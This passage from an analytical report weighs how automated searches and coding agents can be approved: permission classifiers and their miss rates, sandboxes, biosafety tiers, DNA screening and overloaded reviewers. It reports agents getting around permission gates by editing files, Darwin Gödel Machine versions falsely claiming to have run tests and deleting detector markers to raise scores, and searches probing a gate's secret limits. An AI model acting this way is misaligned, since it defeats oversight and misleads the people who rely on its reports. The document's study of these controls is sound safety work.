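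The 13.6% does not necessarily contradict this advice, because the experiment measured people clicking through prompts in the middle of other work. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who works in sessions of about twenty minutes and leaves auto mode to check each action by hand when he touches production infrastructure. He may well catch much more than the testers did, since he reviews few actions and knows they matter. Anthropic has not published a miss rate for people who work like this, so its advice rests on judgement rather than on its data.

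### OpenAI's approach

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on limiting what the agent can do. It runs most commands in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that restricts which files the agent can change and normally has no network access. Codex needs approval only to do something outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends these requests to a second AI agent instead of the user.

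In an example of 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. A reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Users therefore had to answer three requests instead of 720.

In tests, the reviewing agent refused 90.3% of invented cases of overreach. This figure is not comparable with Anthropic's 17% miss rate, because invented dangers may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Trębacz and colleagues don't report how many of the same cases people would have stopped. They describe the same user habits that Anthropic found, including approving commands without understanding them and setting rules that allow every command starting with "python".

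OpenAI's documentation for this system, *Auto-review*, advises users who get too many requests to adjust the sandbox's limits first, for example by letting the agent write to one more folder or run one specific test command. This removes harmless requests from the queue without making the reviewer more lenient.

The documentation also says that Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews, which would suit a long search better than Anthropic's limit of 20 refusals in total. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a search under Anthropic's limit would stop about once every 5,000 harmless candidates. Ten refusals in 50 reviews would almost never happen by chance at that rate, so such a stop would suggest that the search had started to propose a different kind of candidate.

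For developers who build their own agents, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends a pause for approval before actions with side effects, such as cancelling an order, editing data or running a shell command. The program saves its state, so the agent can continue where it stopped even if the answer comes much later. In its advice on cybersecurity work, OpenAI adds that the agent should not act if the review times out. The UK AI Security Institute's *Tool Approval* explains how developers using Inspect, its software for testing AI models, can approve a list of harmless commands automatically and send the rest to a person. Once approval is switched on, Inspect rejects any action that no rule covers.

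Both companies now let a model decide on most routine requests but still recommend that a person review some consequential ones. This is probably sensible for software, where most mistakes are reversible. In a search whose typical test could kill someone, nearly every request would be consequential, so triage would save reviewers little work.

### Independent tests of the classifiers

Outside researchers have found much higher miss rates than the companies report. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on 128 tasks with deliberately vague instructions, such as a request to clean up old files without saying whose. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user was entitled to change.

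Part of the problem was the second tier, edits to project files, which the classifier never examined. These edits made up 36.8% of all the actions that changed something. When the usual command was unavailable, agents often edited a file to get the same effect. Even among the actions it did examine, the classifier missed 70%.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, used the same tasks to compare three products and find out why they failed. They then added to each request a sentence stating which objects the agent was allowed to change, and had the products judge the same actions again.

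| | Misses in the original runs | Misses with the limits stated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% | 8% |
| Codex | 93% | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% |

For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the rule forbidding the action appeared nowhere in the request or in anything the agent had read, so most of the original misses were not failures to recognise danger. A person who didn't know the rules would presumably have approved many of these actions too. Stating the limits also reduced false alarms. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs.

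Using a more capable model did not help in the same way. Two of the three products missed slightly more after the switch. The third product's misses fell from ten in 24 to one, but only because the new model refused to give a verdict in the reasoning stage, and the product counts a refusal as a block.

A search operator could apply this by writing down what counts as dangerous, for example any mixture that could release heat faster than the reactor can remove it. Such rules would help both people and classifiers, but only with dangers that someone has thought of. Yang and colleagues took their rules from the answer key, and some misses remained even then. In one run, Codex's reviewer judged 30 actions to be poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and it approved 16 of them anyway.

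### From commands to candidates

A search would require much lower miss rates than any of these. If it proposes ten dangerous candidates on average, as in the earlier example, reviewers like Anthropic's testers would have about a 0.02% chance of preventing every catastrophe. The classifier, with its 89% catch rate, would have a 33% chance, and adding the testers would raise that only to 35%.

Reviewers in an automated search may do better than Anthropic's testers did, because reviewing can be their only job. The testers were trying to finish a coding task, and each prompt interrupted them. But the commands they reviewed were clearly dangerous, and such cases are usually the easiest to judge. Predicting a reaction from a list of concentrations is harder.

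The classifier's 89% may apply even less well to an automated search. Programmers have written a great deal about what shell commands do, and language models are trained on much of it, but a search for novelty eventually produces proposals that nobody has written about.

Reviewers can't always tell from a command alone what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old build files before recompiling a program. A settings file in the project determines what the command deletes, so the same command can remove temporary files in one project and all the source code in another.

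Researchers used 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a tool that destroyed a protected file. Each task had a matching version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. With Claude Code's auto mode, 63% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The researchers' own system, Caper, runs each command in a sandbox first, shows a language model what changed, and restores the earlier state if the model rejects the changes.

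| What the model saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Also a prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Also the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without a trial run, the model could keep harm low only by also blocking most of the harmless commands. A reviewer approving physical experiments is in the same position, because the trial run itself needs approval. Caper depends on undoing whatever happens in the sandbox, and its designers point out that effects outside the sandbox can't be undone. A search could perhaps tolerate losing 62% of its harmless candidates if the rest still led to useful results, though a programmer could not tolerate losing that share of harmless commands. But with a 3.9% miss rate, ten dangerous candidates would still carry about a one in three chance of at least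 one catastrophe.

A search also has more chances than a coding agent to find a way past its filter, as an agent in the Atari experiments did. A coding agent tries another route after a refusal, but it usually stops after one task, while a search may go through a million candidates.

Some companies already run searches in auto mode. Vorwerck reports that agents at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, work overnight to improve the scores of the company's driving software. An agent studies cases that the software got wrong, proposes a change, runs experiments and builds on the results. One agent ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left three sets of code changes for people to review. The classifier checks the agent's commands, but nobody has to approve each experiment. This is probably reasonable for a search on software, since a bad candidate normally just gets a bad score, and people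 can still reject it before it reaches a car.

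## Approving protocols and risk classes instead of single experiments

Protocol approval is one decision that covers a whole class of evaluations under stated limits. It can let an agent experiment all night without approval for each test. Biologists who work with dangerous organisms do something similar. A committee approves a project and its conditions, and the researchers can then run many experiments without asking again.

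### How biosafety tiers work

Nearly 50 years ago, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) introduced guidelines for research on recombinant DNA, which is DNA that people have joined together from different sources. The current guidelines (NIH, 2024) sort experiments into six tiers.

| Tier | What has to happen first | Example |
|---|---|---|
| III-A | NIH's director and a local committee approve | Making a microbe resistant to a drug that doctors use against it |
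| III-B | NIH's policy office and the committee approve | Cloning genes for extremely potent toxins |
| III-C | The committee approves | Transferring recombinant DNA into people |
| III-D | The committee approves | Growing more than ten litres of modified organisms |
| III-E | The committee receives notice as the work begins | Creating some genetically modified rodents |
| III-F | Nothing (exempt) | Most work with a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* |

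The local committee is an institutional biosafety committee, which every institution with NIH funding for such work must have. It mainly decides what containment a project needs. Each of the four biosafety levels combines laboratory design, safety equipment and working practices. Once the committee has assigned a project to a level, it does not need to predict the result of each experiment, because the containment is supposed to keep anything the experiments are likely to produce inside the room.

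In August 2026, NIH proposed a policy to replace the guidelines and cover other biological hazards too. Under the draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), a committee's approval would last up to three years, after which the researchers would have to apply again. They would also need approval for any change that could affect the original safety assessment. According to a timetable from NIH (2026), the final policy was to be published in fall 2026.

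A three-year approval could cover roughly 175,000 automated tests at the average pace of the GPT-5 protein campaign, about 160 mixtures a day.

The draft would also let one or a few committee members approve some lower-risk work on behalf of the whole committee. The current guidelines do not permit this, according to an NIH (2026) comparison of the old and new rules. But the draft has no tier for work that needs only a notice, so every project it covers would need someone's approval first. A member who had doubts could refer a project to the full committee.

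At the other end of the scale, NIH, which had the most expert reviewers, would decide the containment for new kinds of organism that have no official classification. It would also rule on the first request to handle a highly dangerous organism, or a weakened version of one, under lower containment than usual. NIH would publish these decisions, and the less specialised local committees could then approve similar requests themselves.

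### When one approval can cover a whole class

Let $S$ be the class of tests that a protocol allows, and let $h(x)$ be the worst harm that test $x$ could do under the protocol's limits. If $H$ is the most harm anyone would tolerate, the approval is sound only if

$$\max_{x\in S}h(x)\le H$$

A class isn't safe to approve just because its typical member is safe. In the earlier example of a million candidates, almost every candidate the committee looked at would be harmless, but the search would still run about ten dangerous ones. Checking a sample doesn't help much, since 300 harmless examples show only that the dangerous share is probably below 1%.

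The committee therefore has to find a limit that makes even the worst candidate tolerable. Sometimes this is easy. The protein campaign used 20-microlitre drops. A drop of pure TNT that size would release about 140 joules, roughly the energy of a 14-kilogram weight falling one metre. That could injure someone standing too close but could not destroy a laboratory, whatever recipe the search produced. A limit on volume does much less against an organism that can multiply, so biologists rely on containment.

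A badly chosen limit can look just as strict. In the earlier example of the cooled reactor, a committee might have approved all temperatures between 20°C and 60°C, thinking that only hotter reactions were dangerous. The protocol would then have allowed the explosion at 25°C. A better limit would address the cause of the explosion, which was the build-up of unreacted ingredient. If there are $a$ moles of it in each kilogram of mixture, each mole releases heat $q$, and the mixture has heat capacity $c$, then a sudden reaction with no cooling at all would raise the temperature by

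$$\Delta T=\frac{aq}{c}$$

With $q$ at 100 kilojoules per mole and $c$ at 2 kilojoules per kilogram per degree, two moles per kilogram would heat the mixture by 100°C, but a quarter of a mole per kilogram would heat it by only 12.5°C. If the reactor can withstand that rise and the extra heat doesn't set off another reaction, the committee can cap the total ingredient at a quarter of a mole per kilogram and let the search choose any temperature and flow rate in the range. Someone still has to work out that accumulation is the danger, but only once.

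This can make protocol approval safer than individual review. Suppose a committee has a 1% chance of drawing a boundary that lets in something catastrophic. The chance of a catastrophe caused by that mistake is then at most 1%, however many tests the search runs. If reviewers instead checked the million candidates individually with a 1% miss rate, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 10%. The committee could also spend 1,000 hours on the boundary, a small fraction of the 16,700 hours that one-minute reviews would take.

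The drawback is that if the committee sets the boundary wrongly, the mistake affects every test. All ten dangerous candidates may run, with no later reviewer to stop them.

### How DNA companies screen orders

Companies that make custom DNA check every order, but a person looks at only a few. Some customers need genes from dangerous pathogens to develop vaccines or diagnostic tests, so the companies can't refuse every order for such genes. They have to judge both the sequence and the customer.

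For *Screening State of Play*, Kane and Parker (2024) interviewed 18 organisations in the DNA synthesis business in late 2023. In the usual process, the company verifies the customer's identity, and software compares the requested DNA with known sequences from dangerous organisms. If the closest match is a "sequence of concern", a person reviews the order. The company then asks the customer for evidence of a legitimate purpose and suitable safety arrangements, or for an export licence, and fills or cancels the order.

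In screening orders for synthetic nucleic acids, human review costs far more than the software's part. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* puts the share of orders flagged at about 5% and the review time at up to several hours per flag, because an expert must decide whether the match is real and someone must check the customer. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of £0.53 for screening a flagged order's sequence and £73 for checking whether the customer is legitimate.

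If a filter in a search had the same flag rate, 5%, and each flag took three hours to review, a million candidates would require 150,000 hours of review, or 75 working years. That is nine times as long as spending a minute on every candidate. DNA companies can afford such reviews because customers pay for each order and few orders need one, but several told Kane and Parker that human review slows them down.

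Companies have found some ways to reuse earlier decisions. One company interviewed keeps a list of sequences that a person has already approved, so that its software doesn't flag them again. When the US government wrote its first screening guidance in 2010, some commenters proposed a shared list of approved customers. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, officials rejected this as impractical because companies would have had to reveal their customers to each other and constantly update the list.

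AI could also reduce the cost of screening customers. Acelas and colleagues gave language models and two human experts the same 41 customer profiles and asked them to check affiliations, email addresses and sanctions lists. The best model was right 90.2% of the time and the experts 89.0%. Screening a customer cost $14.04 with people alone and $1.18 with the model's help, including the time a person took to decide what to do with the order.

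The study did not measure whether those decisions were good. The model's part cost about $0.23, so at the $54 an hour the researchers assumed for staff, the person's decision took about a minute. That may be enough time if the model has laid out the evidence clearly, but about one judgement in ten was wrong, and a reviewer who sees only a tidy summary may not notice which one. Acelas and colleagues recommend that people keep the final decision, but this will protect against errors only if reviewers use the minute to question the summary.

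Many companies don't know how well their own screening works. Seven of the organisations Kane and Parker interviewed evaluated their procedures regularly or at random, most often with test sets containing known sequences of concern, a form of seeded testing. Some of the others thought automation made evaluation unnecessary. But people review only what the software flags, so they can find its false alarms but not its misses.

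### US screening rules in late 2026

Until recently, screening in the United States was mostly voluntary. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an article in The Scientist by an author from a DNA company, calls the industry's common protocol useful but "largely an honor system".

On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a national policy on DNA screening. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone with federal life-sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers and use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has checked. NIST will also test the software and the suppliers by trying to get past them. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Institutions that break the rules can lose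 their funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years.

The policy doesn't cover laboratories and companies that receive no federal money. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to extend screening to every supplier, and bills in both chambers would do so in some form.

The policy also covers machines that make DNA inside a customer's own laboratory. Such a machine must run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. A robot in an automated laboratory could have a similar approval gate built in, which would hold even if the automated search or a user tried to skip it.

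Screening compares sequences with known dangers, so it is weakest against new ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) reports NIST's view that AI could design harmful sequences that current tools would not detect. NTI wants future tests of screening software to include AI-designed sequences.

### Laboratories that run themselves

Automated laboratories already use protocol approval, though mostly for work that couldn't hurt anyone. The protein campaign in effect had two risk tiers. GPT-5 could combine approved reagents without further review, but people had to approve new ones, so they made a few decisions about reagents instead of judging 29,527 mixtures.

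Liu and colleagues' chemistry agent likewise worked within limits that a researcher had approved for the whole campaign.

The same arrangement would be harder to trust with hazardous chemicals. An ingredient list is a good boundary only if no mixture it permits is dangerous, and the number of possible mixtures grows very quickly as ingredients are added. The laboratory would need a second check on combinations, and if a language model did this, its errors would matter a great deal. Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models on safety risks in scientific laboratories*, tested 19 models on laboratory safety, and none exceeded 70% accuracy at identifying hazards. Newer models may well do better, but a filter that decides which experiments a person sees would have to miss far fewer than three hazards in ten.

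A White House policy released in July 2026 restricts research that could make pathogens more dangerous. According to the Congressional Research Service, it applies when researchers plan to create an organism they designed on a computer, but it generally doesn't cover purely computational work. An automated search could therefore propose and score designs freely in simulation and would need review only when someone wanted to build one. This keeps the number of reviews small but doesn't address the danger that a harmful design might leak.

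### Sandboxes that people approve once

Software searches can go further, because a computer can contain a program more completely than a building can a virus. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues described in 2025, is a coding agent that rewrites its own code. It keeps an archive of earlier versions, picks one, has it propose a change to itself, and tests the new version on programming problems. Its score on one set of problems rose from 20% to 50%. The researchers ran every version in a sandbox with time limits and monitored the search, but nobody approved the versions individually.

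Approving a sandbox is a protocol approval that covers any program at all. It can replace review of each program only if the worst possible program would be tolerable inside the sandbox, so the sandbox must provide several guarantees.

A candidate running in a sandbox must not be able to affect anything outside it. It can't have network access, passwords, or control of physical equipment, and it must not be able to use up resources that other systems need. A program that moves a robot arm is not in a sandbox in this sense, however well the computer isolates its files.

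The sandbox also has to return to a clean state after each test. Otherwise one candidate could leave behind a file that is harmless until a later candidate runs it, and testing each candidate separately would not reveal the problem.

A search is useful only if some result leaves the sandbox. A score alone poses little risk, but installing the winning program on a real system is a new evaluation without the sandbox's protection, so it needs its own review. Google reviewed AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule in this way before using it in its data centres.

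Finally, the candidates must not be able to change the sandbox or the scoring. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, some versions of the agent falsely claimed to have run tests. Zhang and colleagues tried to fix this through the search itself, scoring versions by how rarely it happened, with the help of special markers in the agent's records. One version got a high score by removing the markers that the detector relied on. The researchers caught it because they could trace every change to the code. No harm resulted, but a search that can disable a detector to raise its score could disable a safety check for the same reason.

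Every candidate also runs in the same kind of sandbox, so any of them could exploit a flaw in it. If one program in 100,000 would do so by chance, a search that runs a million programs will almost certainly include one that does. An operator should therefore judge a sandbox by what a determined attacker could do inside it, even if nobody believes the search is trying to escape.

A high-containment laboratory has the same purpose as a sandbox but can't give the same guarantees, since people walk in and out of it. Accordingly, NIH's draft would require institutions to inspect approved projects periodically and to report every incident in the two highest levels of containment, including equipment failures in which the backup systems worked. An operator who replaces individual reviews with containment needs this kind of information to notice if the containment is getting worse.

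### Reviewers with too little time

Fewer decisions should mean more time for each one, but institutions don't always give reviewers that time. The best evidence of the effect comes from the US patent office. Frakes and Wasserman (2017) studied it in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*

Patent examiners have a set number of hours for each application. The office reduces those hours as it promotes them, and examiners in the highest ordinary grade get about half as many as those in the lowest. Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners through these promotions and accounted for the experience they gained over time. Comparing each examiner with themselves is better than comparing busy examiners with less busy ones, who may differ in other ways.

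Naito's point about overloaded reviewers rests on evidence from patent examiners. After promotions that cut their review hours, examiners searched less and granted more patents, including weaker ones. By these measures, more experienced examiners made worse decisions. Promotion may have changed them in some way unrelated to time, but the simplest explanation is that refusing a patent takes more work than granting one. US law entitles an applicant to a patent unless the examiner finds a reason to refuse it, so an examiner who runs out of time has to grant it.

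A health insurance case shows the opposite default. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that the insurer Cigna used a system to review claims for certain tests and procedures. Software picked out claims in which the treatment did not match the diagnosis on Cigna's list, and company doctors signed the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022, according to ProPublica, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work, compared with 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes on each claim.

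Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine procedures, and nobody was denied care because the reviews took place after treatment. This is a fair point about the harm, since the patients lost money and not treatment. But 1.2 seconds is still too short to read a claim. The doctor's signature suggested that a doctor had made a medical judgement, when in effect the software had decided.

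In both cases, reviewers without enough time gave the answer that took the least work, which was yes for the patent examiners and no for Cigna's doctors. An operator who wants a dangerous search to fail safely should therefore make refusal take less work than approval. For example, a candidate could expire if nobody approves it within a day, and an approval could require the reviewer to write down why the worst plausible outcome is tolerable. Reviewers under pressure would then let good candidates expire rather than approve bad ones. They might also start pasting in the same explanation every time, so the operator would still need to check what they write.

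### Filing a candidate in the wrong tier

The person proposing a candidate usually decides which tier it belongs in. The NIH guidelines make the lead researcher responsible for following the rules, but that researcher also has the most to gain from a lower tier. An experiment that a researcher wrongly treats as exempt may never reach the committee. Even perfect reviewers in the other tiers can't make up for these misses, just as they can't make up for dangerous candidates that a triage filter releases.

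Universities guard against misfiling in different ways. The University of Oregon tells researchers to register any experiment they are unsure about (*Guide to the NIH Guidelines*, 2026). At Appalachian State University, the committee's chair checks each claim that a project is exempt (*Biosafety Procedures*). The University of Mississippi requires committee approval even for exempt experiments. This removes most of the danger of misfiling, but it also removes most of the reduction in reviewing work that an exempt tier would bring.

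A vague boundary makes honest mistakes more likely. Some scientists who supported tighter rules feared that the wording of the White House's July 2026 policy on dangerous pathogen research would confuse people about which studies it covered, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

NIH's draft sensibly bars researchers from assuming that an organism is safe because it isn't on the lists of dangerous ones, and new organisms without a classification go to NIH. For an automated search, the equivalent rule would put anything unrecognised in the highest tier, but a search for novelty would then create a lot of work for reviewers.

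### Harmless steps that are dangerous together

A tier system usually rates the risk of one thing at a time, so it can miss dangers that come from combinations. For example, bleach and ammonia are both ordinary cleaning products and might each be approved separately, but mixing them produces toxic gas.

Reviewing every combination is rarely possible. With 1,000 approved steps, there are 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three. The draft NIH policy gives committees a rule of thumb for organisms with genetic material from several sources. Committees must consider the most dangerous source, and should start by assuming that every sequence will work as it did in its original organism. They must also consider whether the sequences could be more dangerous together than apart, and may require higher containment until this is known.

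Amounts can also add up. One 20-microlitre drop of explosive releases about 140 joules, but a plate with 300 such drops would release about 42,000. A limit per drop therefore doesn't cap the total on a plate, and neither a drop limit nor a plate limit caps the total on the shelf where the robot stores a hundred plates.

A better approach is to set limits on the state of the whole laboratory, such as the total amount of unreacted ingredient in the building or the chemicals in the waste container. Software can check these limits before every step, whatever steps came before. This approach works only for dangers that somebody has thought to measure, but reviewers don't have to imagine 166 million combinations.

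### Proposers who learn where the boundary is

People who know exactly where a boundary lies can plan around it, which is a problem for DNA screening when customers mean harm. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, list "strategic ambiguity" among their goals for 2030. They want companies to reveal so little about their screening that a bad actor can't easily tell which ones might fill a dangerous order. They also want 90% of companies to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests.

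Secrecy is much less useful against an automated search, because the search receives the gate's decision on each candidate. Suppose a gate refuses reactions above a secret temperature. A search could locate the limit to within a millionth of the original range in 20 proposals by always proposing a temperature halfway between the hottest approved one and the coolest refused one. A search that isn't designed to find the limit will still find it, more slowly, if it drops refused candidates and makes small changes to successful ones.

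If hotter reactions give better yields, the search may keep testing candidates just below the temperature limit, and most of its tests will then use conditions that the committee may have regarded as rare extremes. A thermometer that reads two degrees low would be a problem in nearly every one of those tests, but would hardly matter if the candidates were spread evenly across the range.

The committee can allow for this by assuming that every test will take place at the limit it sets, and by setting that limit far enough from the danger to cover errors in measurement and in its own calculations. In the reactor example, if the equipment can stand at most 25°C of sudden heating, the cap of a quarter of a mole leaves a margin of 12.5°C. The search loses whatever it might have found between a quarter and half a mole, unless the operator takes the results so far to the committee and asks for a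 higher limit.
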